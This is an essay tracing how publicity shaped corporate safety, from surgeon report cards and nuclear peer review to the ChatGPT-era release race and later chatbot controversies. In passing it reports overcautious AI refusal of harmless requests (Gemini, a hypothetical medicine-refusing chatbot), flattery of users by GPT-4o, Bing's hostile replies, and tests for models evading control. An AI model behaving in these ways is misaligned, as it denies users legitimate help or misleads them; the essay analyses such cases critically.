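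Investors may have stopped reacting to recalls because they had come to expect them, as Stephan suggests. If so, a poor safety record could lower a company's share price gradually, without a sudden fall that an event study could detect. Recalls can also improve safety without much pressure from investors. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, studied 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. Publicity may have encouraged the carmakers to improve, but the cost of repairs may have done so too.

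### Better ratings and worse care

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart bypass surgery, showing how the patients of particular hospitals and surgeons had fared. The purpose was to steer patients toward good surgeons and encourage the others to improve. The report cards did affect careers. In Pennsylvania, surgeons with poor ratings or none treated fewer patients, although hospitals did not, as Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*

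But a surgeon can improve a rating by operating better or by avoiding patients who are likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on Medicare patients and found that the report cards led to such avoidance. Hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover, according to a University of Bristol summary of the study. One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that more of the severely ill patients who did have surgery had it at teaching hospitals, which may be better at difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the report cards did harm, at least in the short run, by raising spending and worsening health, especially for sicker patients.

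The best evidence that a company could respond to publicity by becoming less useful without becoming safer comes from surgeons who improved their public records by turning away the sickest patients. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines will produce fewer embarrassing answers, but some users will then rely on a worse source. A developer could also improve its published results by dropping the tests on which its models do badly.

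### When one accident threatens every company

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged trust in nuclear power, not just in the company that ran the plant. Other operators realized that a second serious accident at any plant could close their own, and before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, compare a plant with the industry's best practice, and the institute then rates it. INPO does not publish the ratings, but other chief executives hear about them, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

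Public attention therefore led to a system that works mainly in private. Operators fear the public's reaction to an accident, but their peers and insurers, with help from the government, put pressure on a careless plant before an accident happens. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the federal regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown and after INPO had taken its criticism to the company's board. American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but regulation also became stricter, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

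A shared reputation does not automatically make companies careful. Suppose ten companies would share the damage from an accident equally, and one of them is considering a $30 million precaution that would lower the industry's expected losses by $100 million. That company would pay the whole $30 million but save only $10 million itself. Every company in this position has too little reason to be careful, even though it would like the others to be. INPO's inspections help because they make it harder for a company to benefit from the industry's reputation without helping to maintain it.

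*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this argument to frontier AI developers. An "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each developer has too little reason to prevent one. Trout connects this problem to the unilateralist's curse, in which any of several groups can take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Trout's remedy resembles the insurance side of the nuclear system. Governments would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would then have a financial stake in the others' safety and a way to demand better practices from them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the idea, nevertheless thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene.

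Restaurant chains, the closest thing in these studies to companies with high name recognition, offer some direct evidence of free riding. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep their kitchens clean. But franchised restaurants, which independent owners run under the chain's name, tended to free-ride on its reputation by putting less effort into hygiene. Hygiene grades still led to a significant improvement, so a well-known name did not fully substitute for inspection results.

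Companies do not always share a reputation, either. After the recall of Firestone tires used on the Ford Explorer, the main competitors of both companies gained market value, according to *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004). Customers could switch to another brand of tire, but people who had begun to fear nuclear power were not reassured that a different company ran their local reactor. AI could follow either pattern. If a chatbot gives false answers, some users will probably switch to a rival, which encourages the developer to fix the problem. A catastrophe would be more likely to turn people against AI in general.

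Most of the nuclear operators also sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and some of the information they would have to show an inspector is commercially valuable.

### Which conditions AI meets

In these cases, publicity made businesses more careful when someone could measure the danger, people could tell who was responsible, the fix was affordable, and the audience could punish the business. AI's visible harms meet these conditions much better than its severe hazards do.

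**Someone can measure the danger.** Inspectors could look for missing guardrails and dirty kitchens before anyone was injured or got food poisoning, and anyone could understand those dangers. Reporters can similarly check a chatbot for visible harms, although one terrible answer does not show how often it gives them. For severe hazards, a developer or an outside tester can check whether a model has dangerous knowledge or tries to evade control. These tests could serve the same purpose as kitchen inspections, but there is no history of AI catastrophes to check their predictions against. Even with decades of hospital records, economists still disagree about whether better hygiene scores prevented illness.

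**People can tell who is responsible.** OSHA's press releases named the employer, and restaurants displayed their grades in their windows. A false answer in ChatGPT appears under a well-known name. Responsibility is less clear when another company builds a product on a developer's model, because users may blame only the company they know. For severe hazards, a test result can identify the developer before any harm occurs. After a disaster, it may be hard to prove which model contributed, particularly if an attacker used several. The public might then blame the whole industry, which would bring back the free-rider problem.

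**Fixing the danger is easier than the alternatives**, such as hiding it or avoiding whatever the public is measuring. Restaurants could clean their kitchens at a modest cost. Surgeons found it easier to avoid risky patients than to improve. A developer can usually stop a chatbot from repeating a particular offensive answer, but making it reliably accurate is much harder, so the developer may make it refuse too many questions instead. Some safeguards against severe hazards, such as blocking questions about dangerous pathogens, may also be fairly cheap. Delaying a powerful model is expensive if a rival will take its customers, since a prize for being first acts like an extra cost of safety, as in the media game. The developer would lose less money by not looking for the danger, or by not publishing what the tests found.

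**The audience has the power to punish.** This may be the most important condition for publicity to improve safety, because OSHA's press releases made no difference where unions were weak. It seems to hold for harms that chatbot users can see, since they can easily leave. But that threat is weak if few people leave, and ChatGPT's early errors drove few away.

Severe hazards can harm people who have never used the product, and its users have little reason to leave while it works well for them. Trout argues that markets discipline companies much less for catastrophes that harm outsiders than for accidents that harm customers. Pressure would have to come from people with another kind of power over the company. Researchers whom a developer can't easily replace are a little like unionized workers, if enough of them are willing to act together. Insurers could raise a careless developer's premiums,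 and a regulator could stop a release, as the nuclear regulator stopped the reactors at Peach Bottom.

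## The release race after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

Unlike the factories and restaurants in those studies, AI developers were racing each other. In the months around ChatGPT's release, several large companies had to choose between protecting their established names and catching up with a newer competitor. Outsiders could follow much of what happened because employees talked to reporters or leaked documents.

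### Learning to fear embarrassment

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users goaded it into calling for a race war and suggesting that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Two years later, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that could phone a restaurant and book a table without disclosing that it was a bot. Consumers objected, and Google employees were protesting a contract to provide computer vision for Pentagon drones. Google published AI principles that year, after both protests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from January 2023.

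The Post's reporters interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta. Some Google staff were frustrated that managers kept the most advanced systems from becoming products because they feared bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias. One person familiar with Meta's internal discussions described a similar fear there. Employees had to answer questions about how the public might misinterpret their work before launching a product or publishing research, and public relations staff reviewed some projects. People who wanted faster releases may have exaggerated how timid their employers were, but they had little reason to invent the fear of publicity, and it matches what Google's leaders told their own staff.

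In August 2022, Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. In December, Pichai and Dean told employees why the company would not yet go further. The Independent and Gizmodo both relied on the same CNBC report for their accounts of that meeting. Google worried that LaMDA would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. It already used some of the technology in its search engine, for example to recognize when a person might need help, and planned to keep it mainly in such roles until it was more reliable. But Dean also said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, told the Post that the company had planned to release it fully by the end of 2022. If Lemoine was right, Google was close to a release before ChatGPT appeared.

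Meta had less success with caution. In August 2022 it released a little-remembered chatbot called Blenderbot. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said it was boring "because it was made safe". Meta had directed it to change the subject when a user asked about religion, for example, whereas ChatGPT would discuss falsehoods in the Quran or write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress. LeCun's explanation is convenient for Meta, since the chatbot may simply not have been very good. Meta's precautions made Blenderbot duller but didn't spare the company embarrassment. The chatbot made racist comments soon after its release, and Meta defended it and left it up.

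In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a scientific research tool that could summarize papers. Scholars complained that its summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased, and Meta withdrew it after three days. This is the clearest example of the scrutiny effect before ChatGPT. The failure was easy to see, the critics were experts who could check the answers, and everyone knew it was Meta's product. Meta also lost little by withdrawing a demonstration that had few users and brought in no money.

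Before ChatGPT, cautious companies were already losing attention to less cautious rivals. OpenAI had built guardrails into DALL-E 2, its image generator, to limit abuse. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* describes how a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, then "stole Dall-E's thunder" with a similar service that had far fewer limits.

### A launch that surprised its maker

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to make it famous. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch (quoted in Willison, 2023). Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people used it in the first five days, and by the following spring it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

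That surprise is useful evidence that Google was reacting to the public's response. If OpenAI had planned a blockbuster and Google had seen it coming, Google might have changed course for other reasons. ChatGPT became popular within days, and Google changed course within weeks. The technology was less of a surprise. LeCun called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary", and Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech with no such stake, said it was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had developed.

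Attention quickly turned to Google, much of it criticism for being slow. Six days after the launch, Carpenter (2022) published *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* Technology commentators on Twitter predicted the end of Google's search engine. On Blind, an app where technology workers post anonymously, people asked dozens of questions about whether Google could compete. David Ha, a well-known researcher who had recently left Google, warned on Twitter that unless the company started shipping, it would be remembered for training people who went on to deploy the technology elsewhere. Before November 2022, the press had mostly embarrassed companies for releasing bad AI products, but now Google was getting bad press for not having released a product like ChatGPT.

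### What the companies did next

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives that included Dean and the company's chief legal officer, met to discuss Google's AI plans. That month Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time there since 2019, returned for several meetings at Pichai's invitation and approved plans to add chatbot features to its search engine. Pichai declared the "code red". Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted.

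Many of those products had little to do with ChatGPT. They included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a tool for viewing shoes in 3D and a green-screen feature for YouTube. The council was also reviewing plans for a third version of AI Test Kitchen, a project that must have started before ChatGPT. So the code red seems to have sped up and expanded work that was already under way.

The slides behind the Times report are the best evidence that Google relaxed its reviews. Besides the "Green Lane" and the plan to "recalibrate" acceptable risk, they included a proposal to find ways for AI teams to review their own work. This could weaken oversight even if the official standards stayed the same, because a team with a deadline would be judging whether its own product was ready. Altman mocked the plan on Twitter, writing that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI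 would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. At about the same time, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was urging competitors to be more careful.

The evidence about Meta is much thinner. One employee told the Post that colleagues had circulated memos asking the company to approve AI products faster. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always looked for efficient review processes but put making the right decisions first. The memos show that some staff wanted faster approvals, but not that managers granted them.

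Microsoft unveiled a chatbot inside its Bing search engine in February 2023 and limited it soon after launch. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, about six weeks after Microsoft's event. In March, two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the release because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. This account comes from a Times investigation excerpted by Picciano in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. Its reporters drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies, who described a new willingness to take risks with ethical guidelines.

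The same investigation uncovered an email in which Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. Schillace argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long term just because it started first, and that its lead is sometimes a matter of weeks. His argument matches the race models, in which arriving early brings a large reward. Like Choi and colleagues' model, it also assumes that a company can still stop the harm after release.

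| What happened | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Google held LaMDA back, December 2022 | One CNBC report of a staff meeting | Google's leaders gave reputation as a reason for waiting |
| Google sped up its reviews, by January 2023 | A slide presentation seen by the Times | Google changed its procedures and planned to accept more risk |
| Meta staff asked for faster approvals, January 2023 | One employee | Some staff wanted more speed |
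| Schillace dismissed fixable problems, March 2023 | An email seen by the Times | One executive's view, a month after Bing's chatbot appeared |
| Google reviewers opposed its chatbot, March 2023 | The Times investigation | At least two reviewers objected and Google went ahead |

Many other articles repeated the story of Google's code red and green lane, but the Post and Axios both relied on earlier reports for it, so the number of articles makes the evidence look broader than it is.

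The dates also weaken the usual account of Microsoft's chatbot launch. Schillace wrote the email after Microsoft had unveiled the chatbot, so it cannot explain the launch. Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had also raised concerns about the technology behind a planned chatbot around May 2022, ten months before the Google reviewers raised theirs. They warned that it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Microsoft was therefore planning a chatbot, and going ahead despite objections, about half a year before ChatGPT became famous, though ChatGPT's popularity may have brought the launch forward.

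Google is the better example of the competition effect, because its leaders publicly defended waiting in December and then released a chatbot in March over its own reviewers' objections. But nobody knows whether those reviewers could have stopped a release a year earlier. Both companies took more risk than before, though they kept some precautions. They said they had limited the scope of their first releases and built filters against hate speech and other obvious harms.

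### Other reasons to hurry

One could argue that Google was defending its search revenue that winter and that fame did not influence its decisions. Its search business was worth $149 billion, and D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director, said ChatGPT had shown what "a compelling new search experience could look like".

Before ChatGPT, the search business had given Google a reason to wait, since a chatbot's answers left less room for ads. Google might also be liable if an answer was harmful or plagiarized. Employees had sent memos for years proposing chat features in search, with little result. The revenue was the same before and after ChatGPT, but watching millions of people try a rival's product led managers to believe that users might get their answers somewhere else. The threat to search therefore explains how a rival's fame put pressure on Google, and is not an alternative to fame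 as an explanation. It also explains why Google planned to be strictest about facts and misinformation in the search demonstration, since an unreliable search engine would have driven away the users it was trying to keep.

Falling share prices are a more independent explanation. The Post noted that the companies became more willing to take risks as technology shares were tumbling. Google announced about 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Pichai's message to staff twice mentioned the company's early investments in AI. Microsoft cut jobs the same week. In *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the remaining staff to "raise the bar and perform better than the competition". Pressure from investors might well lead a company to rush out its most exciting technology, but technology shares had been falling for most of 2022, and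 that December Google was still telling employees why it would hold LaMDA back. The financial pressure probably made ChatGPT's success more alarming, but it had not been enough on its own to produce a release.

In the year or so before January 2023, Google also lost leading AI researchers, who left to start companies including Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Inflection AI. Some wanted their work to reach the public, and releasing it also let them learn from users. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time Character.AI applied feedback from its users. Riedl made a similar point about OpenAI, which had spent two years collecting the public's ratings of its models' answers. Both examples support the assumption in Choi and colleagues' model that a company gains an advantage from user data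 by releasing early.

Most of these departures came before ChatGPT, so they would have pushed Google toward a release even if OpenAI had remained obscure. They may help explain why Google was already preparing one. But they had been going on for months before Google declared a code red, so they do not explain its timing.

Microsoft was worried about its rivals' abilities years before ChatGPT. In a 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted he had been "highly dismissive" of some of its rivals' AI work. Fortune (2024) reported that Scott began "to take things more seriously" when he saw that Google and OpenAI had built infrastructure for training language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. The public knew almost nothing about that infrastructure. Competition can make a company hurry without public attention, and it may have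 done more than public attention to hurry Microsoft.

Timnit Gebru had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until, as the Post put it, Google fired her over a paper that criticized large language models. She thought Google had been cautious because it had no business incentive strong enough to justify risking its reputation. Once ChatGPT seemed to threaten its core business, Google had that incentive. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, expected companies like Google to increasingly sideline their internal critics. Gebru doubted this would change much, because those critics had never had power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting".

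Gebru's account fits the evidence well, though she had been in a bitter dispute with Google. It explains how Google could be cautious in early December and in a hurry by January without anyone there changing their mind about the danger. It also suggests that scrutiny had a real but weak effect. Fear of embarrassment held back a product while Google had little reason to sell it, but stopped doing so soon after Google had a strong reason.

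### Fewer sins to pay for

A Google employee who worked on AI told the Post that people saw OpenAI as newer and more exciting, with "fewer sins to pay for", so it could get away with more "for now". If that is right, an established name makes a company careful because the public judges its mistakes more harshly than a new company's.

Galactica and ChatGPT, which were released within weeks of each other and both confidently stated falsehoods, seem to support this. Meta withdrew Galactica in three days, while OpenAI became the most talked-about company in technology. But the products also had different uses. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for science, and scientists care a great deal about whether a summary is accurate, whereas ChatGPT's users were often asking for pirate voices and college essays. ChatGPT may also have been more fun, and people forgive a lot in a product they enjoy. One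 anonymous employee's impression of public opinion isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, particularly when that employee worked for one of the companies with a damaged reputation.

Microsoft is a poor fit for the theory that name recognition makes developers cautious. It had one of the best-known names in the world and was responsible for Tay, the industry's most notorious chatbot failure, yet it released a chatbot before Google did. Google was probably held back by the risk to its famous search engine rather than by its fame as such. Few people relied on Bing, so a bad answer there could do Microsoft much less damage than the same answer could do to Google. Microsoft could also gain a lot. In *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Hao said that the partnership with OpenAI revived the image of Microsoft, which had been seen as a slow giant whose consumer products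 nobody much liked.

OpenAI could not remain a newcomer for long. Hao, who with Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees, reported that ChatGPT's success deepened a divide between two groups inside the company. Those who wanted to build products saw that the technology could make a lot of money and pressed for more launches. Those who feared catastrophic risks saw 100 million people using a tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. In this account, fame made some employees more cautious and others less so. The conflict contributed to the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back within days. Hao stressed that nobody outside knew exactly why the board had acted, so the firing is poor evidence that concern about safety had grown strong enough to stop a release.

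Google also embarrassed itself by hurrying. Its first demonstration of Bard, in February 2023, went so badly that employees called it "demoralizing" and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost market value. Mollman (2023) reported that employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a staff meeting in early March. The Times nevertheless found that Google launched Bard later that month over its reviewers' objections. The public failure had increased demand for a better plan, but it apparently didn't create much pressure to delay the release.

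### Claude stays in the laboratory

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared and chose not to release it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) states that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, decided to prioritize safety research over public deployment, and began deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller.

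In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees, and the team was in awe of what it had built. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei later explained that he had kept Claude in internal testing because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after his decision, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

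All of this rests on the company's own account. But the company gave the outline early, and the part about the race fits its other statements at the time. For example, it wrote that it generally avoided publishing research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. Other motives could have played a part. For instance, a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve a million users.

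*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief that Helen Toner and co-authors wrote for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal. A costly signal is more believable than a statement because the sender pays a price, whether political, reputational or monetary. The brief distinguishes four ways of paying:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
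- **Sunk costs** are paid from the start, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, such as the cost of continued verification.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them over time.

Toner and co-authors classified Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost. They argued that Anthropic had given up future revenue to promote responsible norms in the industry, rather than to win a larger market share later. They contrasted this restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes the comparison harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

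Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and in 2026 Amodei said that the company had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that", as NDTV reported. But how much the decision shows about Anthropic's intent depends on what the company expected to lose. OpenAI's employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract at most 100,000 users in a week. If Anthropic had similar expectations, it believed it was giving up much less than it actually did.

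Anthropic also recovered some of the cost of the delay. Many people in the AI safety community took the decision as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and the company kept that reputation while raising more than $7 billion. Jack Clark, its policy chief, told Perrigo that Anthropic's "essential bet" was that safer technology makes more money. The delay therefore looks more like a reducible cost than an installment cost. It can still be good evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic could not have been sure in 2022 that it would benefit from the reputation.

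In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can persuade its rivals to hurry less by credibly committing to a slower approach. But Anthropic publicly explained its decision to delay Claude only in March 2023, after the race had started and too late to slow its rivals in 2022. Some people in the AI safety community wondered whether news of Claude had leaked to OpenAI and helped inspire ChatGPT, though one who raised the idea put the chance at only about 30%. If that happened, a secret model with no public commitment behind it encouraged the race that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

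Amodei claimed only that "probably the world gained a few months", which seems about right as an upper limit. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, and the public had loved it as much as ChatGPT, the frenzy would have begun about three months earlier. The gain came from Anthropic not starting the race, and there is no sign that its restraint slowed OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also held back only as long as the others did. Amodei recalled reasoning that once the arms race had "kicked off", Anthropic could release its model too. This corresponds to the case in Choi and colleagues' model in which each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

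The theory about sins also doesn't fully explain Anthropic's decision. In 2022 the general public had barely heard of Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither had a large brand to protect. Yet Anthropic waited while OpenAI released its chatbot, so something other than fame must explain the difference, most likely their leaders' beliefs about the danger of a race.

### Did ChatGPT's release do more good than harm?

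OpenAI believed that a developer should deal with the risks it can predict and then release the product to the public, often as a test version, because only real-world use shows what harm it does. Ethicists who disagreed feared that billions of people could encounter false information and fake photos before specialists had studied the risks.

ChatGPT's users revealed abuses that OpenAI had not expected, which supports the argument that use teaches developers things that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI intended the release to be gradual, but it expected 100,000 users and got a million in five days, which was too many for a small experiment. Google was collecting reactions to LaMDA from a limited number of people, and Anthropic did safety research on Claude for months without releasing it. These approaches would probably have revealed less about how the public behaves, but at much lower risk.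 Learning from public use works best for visible harms, because a company cannot responsibly wait for a severe hazard to occur in order to discover it.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defended the release on different grounds in 2023, arguing that ChatGPT had alerted the public to the risk. Events over the next few months gave his argument some support. More than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, and President Biden said that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. In July, Amodei told US senators that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. Hao recalled that policymakers had barely been thinking about OpenAI before ChatGPT. The European Union's AI law is not evidence for Critch's argument, since it was proposed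 in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

Amodei, who had worried about these dangers for years, said in a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that public awareness of the risks had gone somewhat worse than he expected and that governments had not acted to address them. He compared AI to a tsunami visible on the horizon, which people were explaining away as "a trick of the light". Amodei runs an AI company, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the public understands AI, but his complaint points to a weakness in Critch's argument. ChatGPT made people notice AI in general, and people can hear about a chatbot every day without thinking about catastrophe.

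Critics of the release reply that fame also brought in money, which shortened the time available for safety work. Microsoft, already a partner, invested $10 billion in OpenAI. By 2024, Amodei put the cost of training the most advanced models at around $1 billion each, and the next generation was on track to cost about $10 billion. Few investors would have paid such sums for a technology with no customers. But Anthropic reported in 2023 that the computation used for the largest models had already been growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, long before the public took an interest. ChatGPT's fame may have sustained that growth more than it accelerated it. Some of the money also paid for safety research, which Anthropic argues has to be done on large, expensive models.

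Much of this dispute depends on how soon another chatbot would have drawn as much attention if ChatGPT had not been released. Google, Meta and Anthropic all had chatbots, and Pichai believed that Google would have launched one within months. If one of those had caused the same excitement, safety researchers lost only a few months because of ChatGPT, and the public started paying attention only a few months early. Both sides would then be overstating ChatGPT's effect. But Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, in August 2022, and it attracted almost no interest. If the next one had been as dull, the race and the public attention might both have come considerably later.

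## What companies changed after public outcry

By 2023, millions of people were using chatbots, and a bizarre or offensive answer could reach the news within hours. Companies often changed something soon afterward. The table compares ten such episodes from 2023 to 2026. The list overstates how effective outcries are, because companies that withdraw a product make the news more often than companies that ignore a complaint.

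Companies rarely disclose what a change cost them, so the table shows what they gave up instead of an amount of money. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, has the same limitation. When a filing did not disclose the relevant risk, the comparison could not show whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had left the cost out.

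| Episode | Time until the company acted | What changed | What the company gave up | Did the change last? | Visible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | About 10 days after launch | Microsoft capped the length of chats | Long chats, which most users did not need | No, the caps were four times as high within five weeks | Yes |
| ChatGPT data breach and an order from Italy's data protection authority, 2023 | Unknown | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy | Its Italian users for a time | Until OpenAI had fixed several violations | Partly |
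| False historical pictures from Google's chatbot, Gemini, February 2024 | Less than a week | Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people | One feature | For six months | Yes |
| Absurd answers in Google's AI search summaries, May 2024 | About a week | Google made more than a dozen technical fixes | Summaries for some searches | Partly, since reporters found new errors by January 2026 | Yes |
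| Vox's report on OpenAI's exit contracts, May 2024 | 1 day | OpenAI dropped a threat to former employees' shares | A way to keep them quiet | Yes, for those it released | No |
| Lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, 2024 | Unknown | Character.AI announced new safety staff | Their salaries | Unknown | Partly |
| Flattery from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, April 2025 | 2 days | OpenAI restored an earlier version and promised stricter reviews | An update that test users had liked | Unknown for the reviews | Yes |
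| Criticism of ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI changed the replies and added reminders to take breaks | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Wrong medical information in Google's search summaries, January 2026 | Unknown | Google removed summaries for certain phrases | Very little | Rewording a search could bring a summary back | Yes |
| Sexualized pictures of real people from xAI's chatbot, Grok, January 2026 | About a week | X limited the tool to paying users, then blocked some edits | Free users' access and some requests | Partly | Yes |

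### Users who wanted longer chats

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was little more than a week old when newspapers began to report its hostile replies. It told The Washington Post that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist (Prakash, 2023). On February 17, Microsoft limited each session to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. The limit was crude because it cut off harmless long chats too, but it disrupted little use, since most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more.

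Users soon asked for longer chats. The following Tuesday, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft said it was responding to their feedback and intended to go further. The daily limit rose to 100 on February 24, and on March 8 both limits rose, to 10 turns a session and 120 a day, Digital Trends (2023) reported. By March 25, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), the limits were 20 turns a session and 200 a day, four times the limits of five weeks earlier.

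Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, credited the March 8 increase to engineers' "steady progress" on quality, and a better model would need less strict limits. Better quality can hardly explain the first increase, which came only four days after the limits were imposed, though going from five turns to six was not very risky. The limits probably gave Microsoft a few weeks to improve the chatbot. The company imposed them because of bad publicity, and user demand influenced how soon it loosened them.

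### Google turned off one feature and repaired another

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot (formerly Bard) the ability to make pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, including some of racially diverse Nazis. Google switched the feature off the same week the pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. CEO Sundar Pichai told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, better launch processes and more testing, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

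The mistake came partly from an earlier attempt to avoid embarrassment, much as the surgeons turned away very sick patients to improve their ratings. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid producing violent or sexually explicit pictures, as earlier image generators had. Google also wanted requests for, say, a football player to show a range of people, but the tuning did not make an exception for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious over time that it refused harmless requests.

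Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people on August 28, six months after pausing it, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). In *New in Gemini*, Google announced that paying customers would get the feature first, and that the company had improved its tests and tried harder to provoke failures before release. A six-month pause with new testing is one of the more substantial precautions in the table, though the feature had existed for only three weeks, so few people probably depended on it.

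In his apology, Raghavan described Gemini as separate from Google's search engine and recommended the search engine for reliable information. Three months later, Google faced embarrassment over the search engine, which had begun showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its US results. One summary suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another drew on a satirical article to answer a question about how many rocks to eat.

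About a week after the complaints began, Google published *AI Overviews*, which listed some of its fixes. It had restricted the use of satire and forum posts in its AI summaries and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of searches. Google also said that many of the most alarming screenshots were fake. It found content that violated its policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique searches with a summary, but this figure counts only harmful or obscene content, not every wrong answer. Search Engine Roundtable wrote that the feature was "here to stay".

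Google had promised to improve its launches after the Gemini episode, and it did test the summaries extensively before release, including on a share of real searches. The testing still missed errors that users found within days. Google probably repaired the summaries instead of withdrawing them because they were part of its main business and, by its own account, made people more satisfied with search results. Pictures of people, by contrast, were a side feature that it could easily do without.

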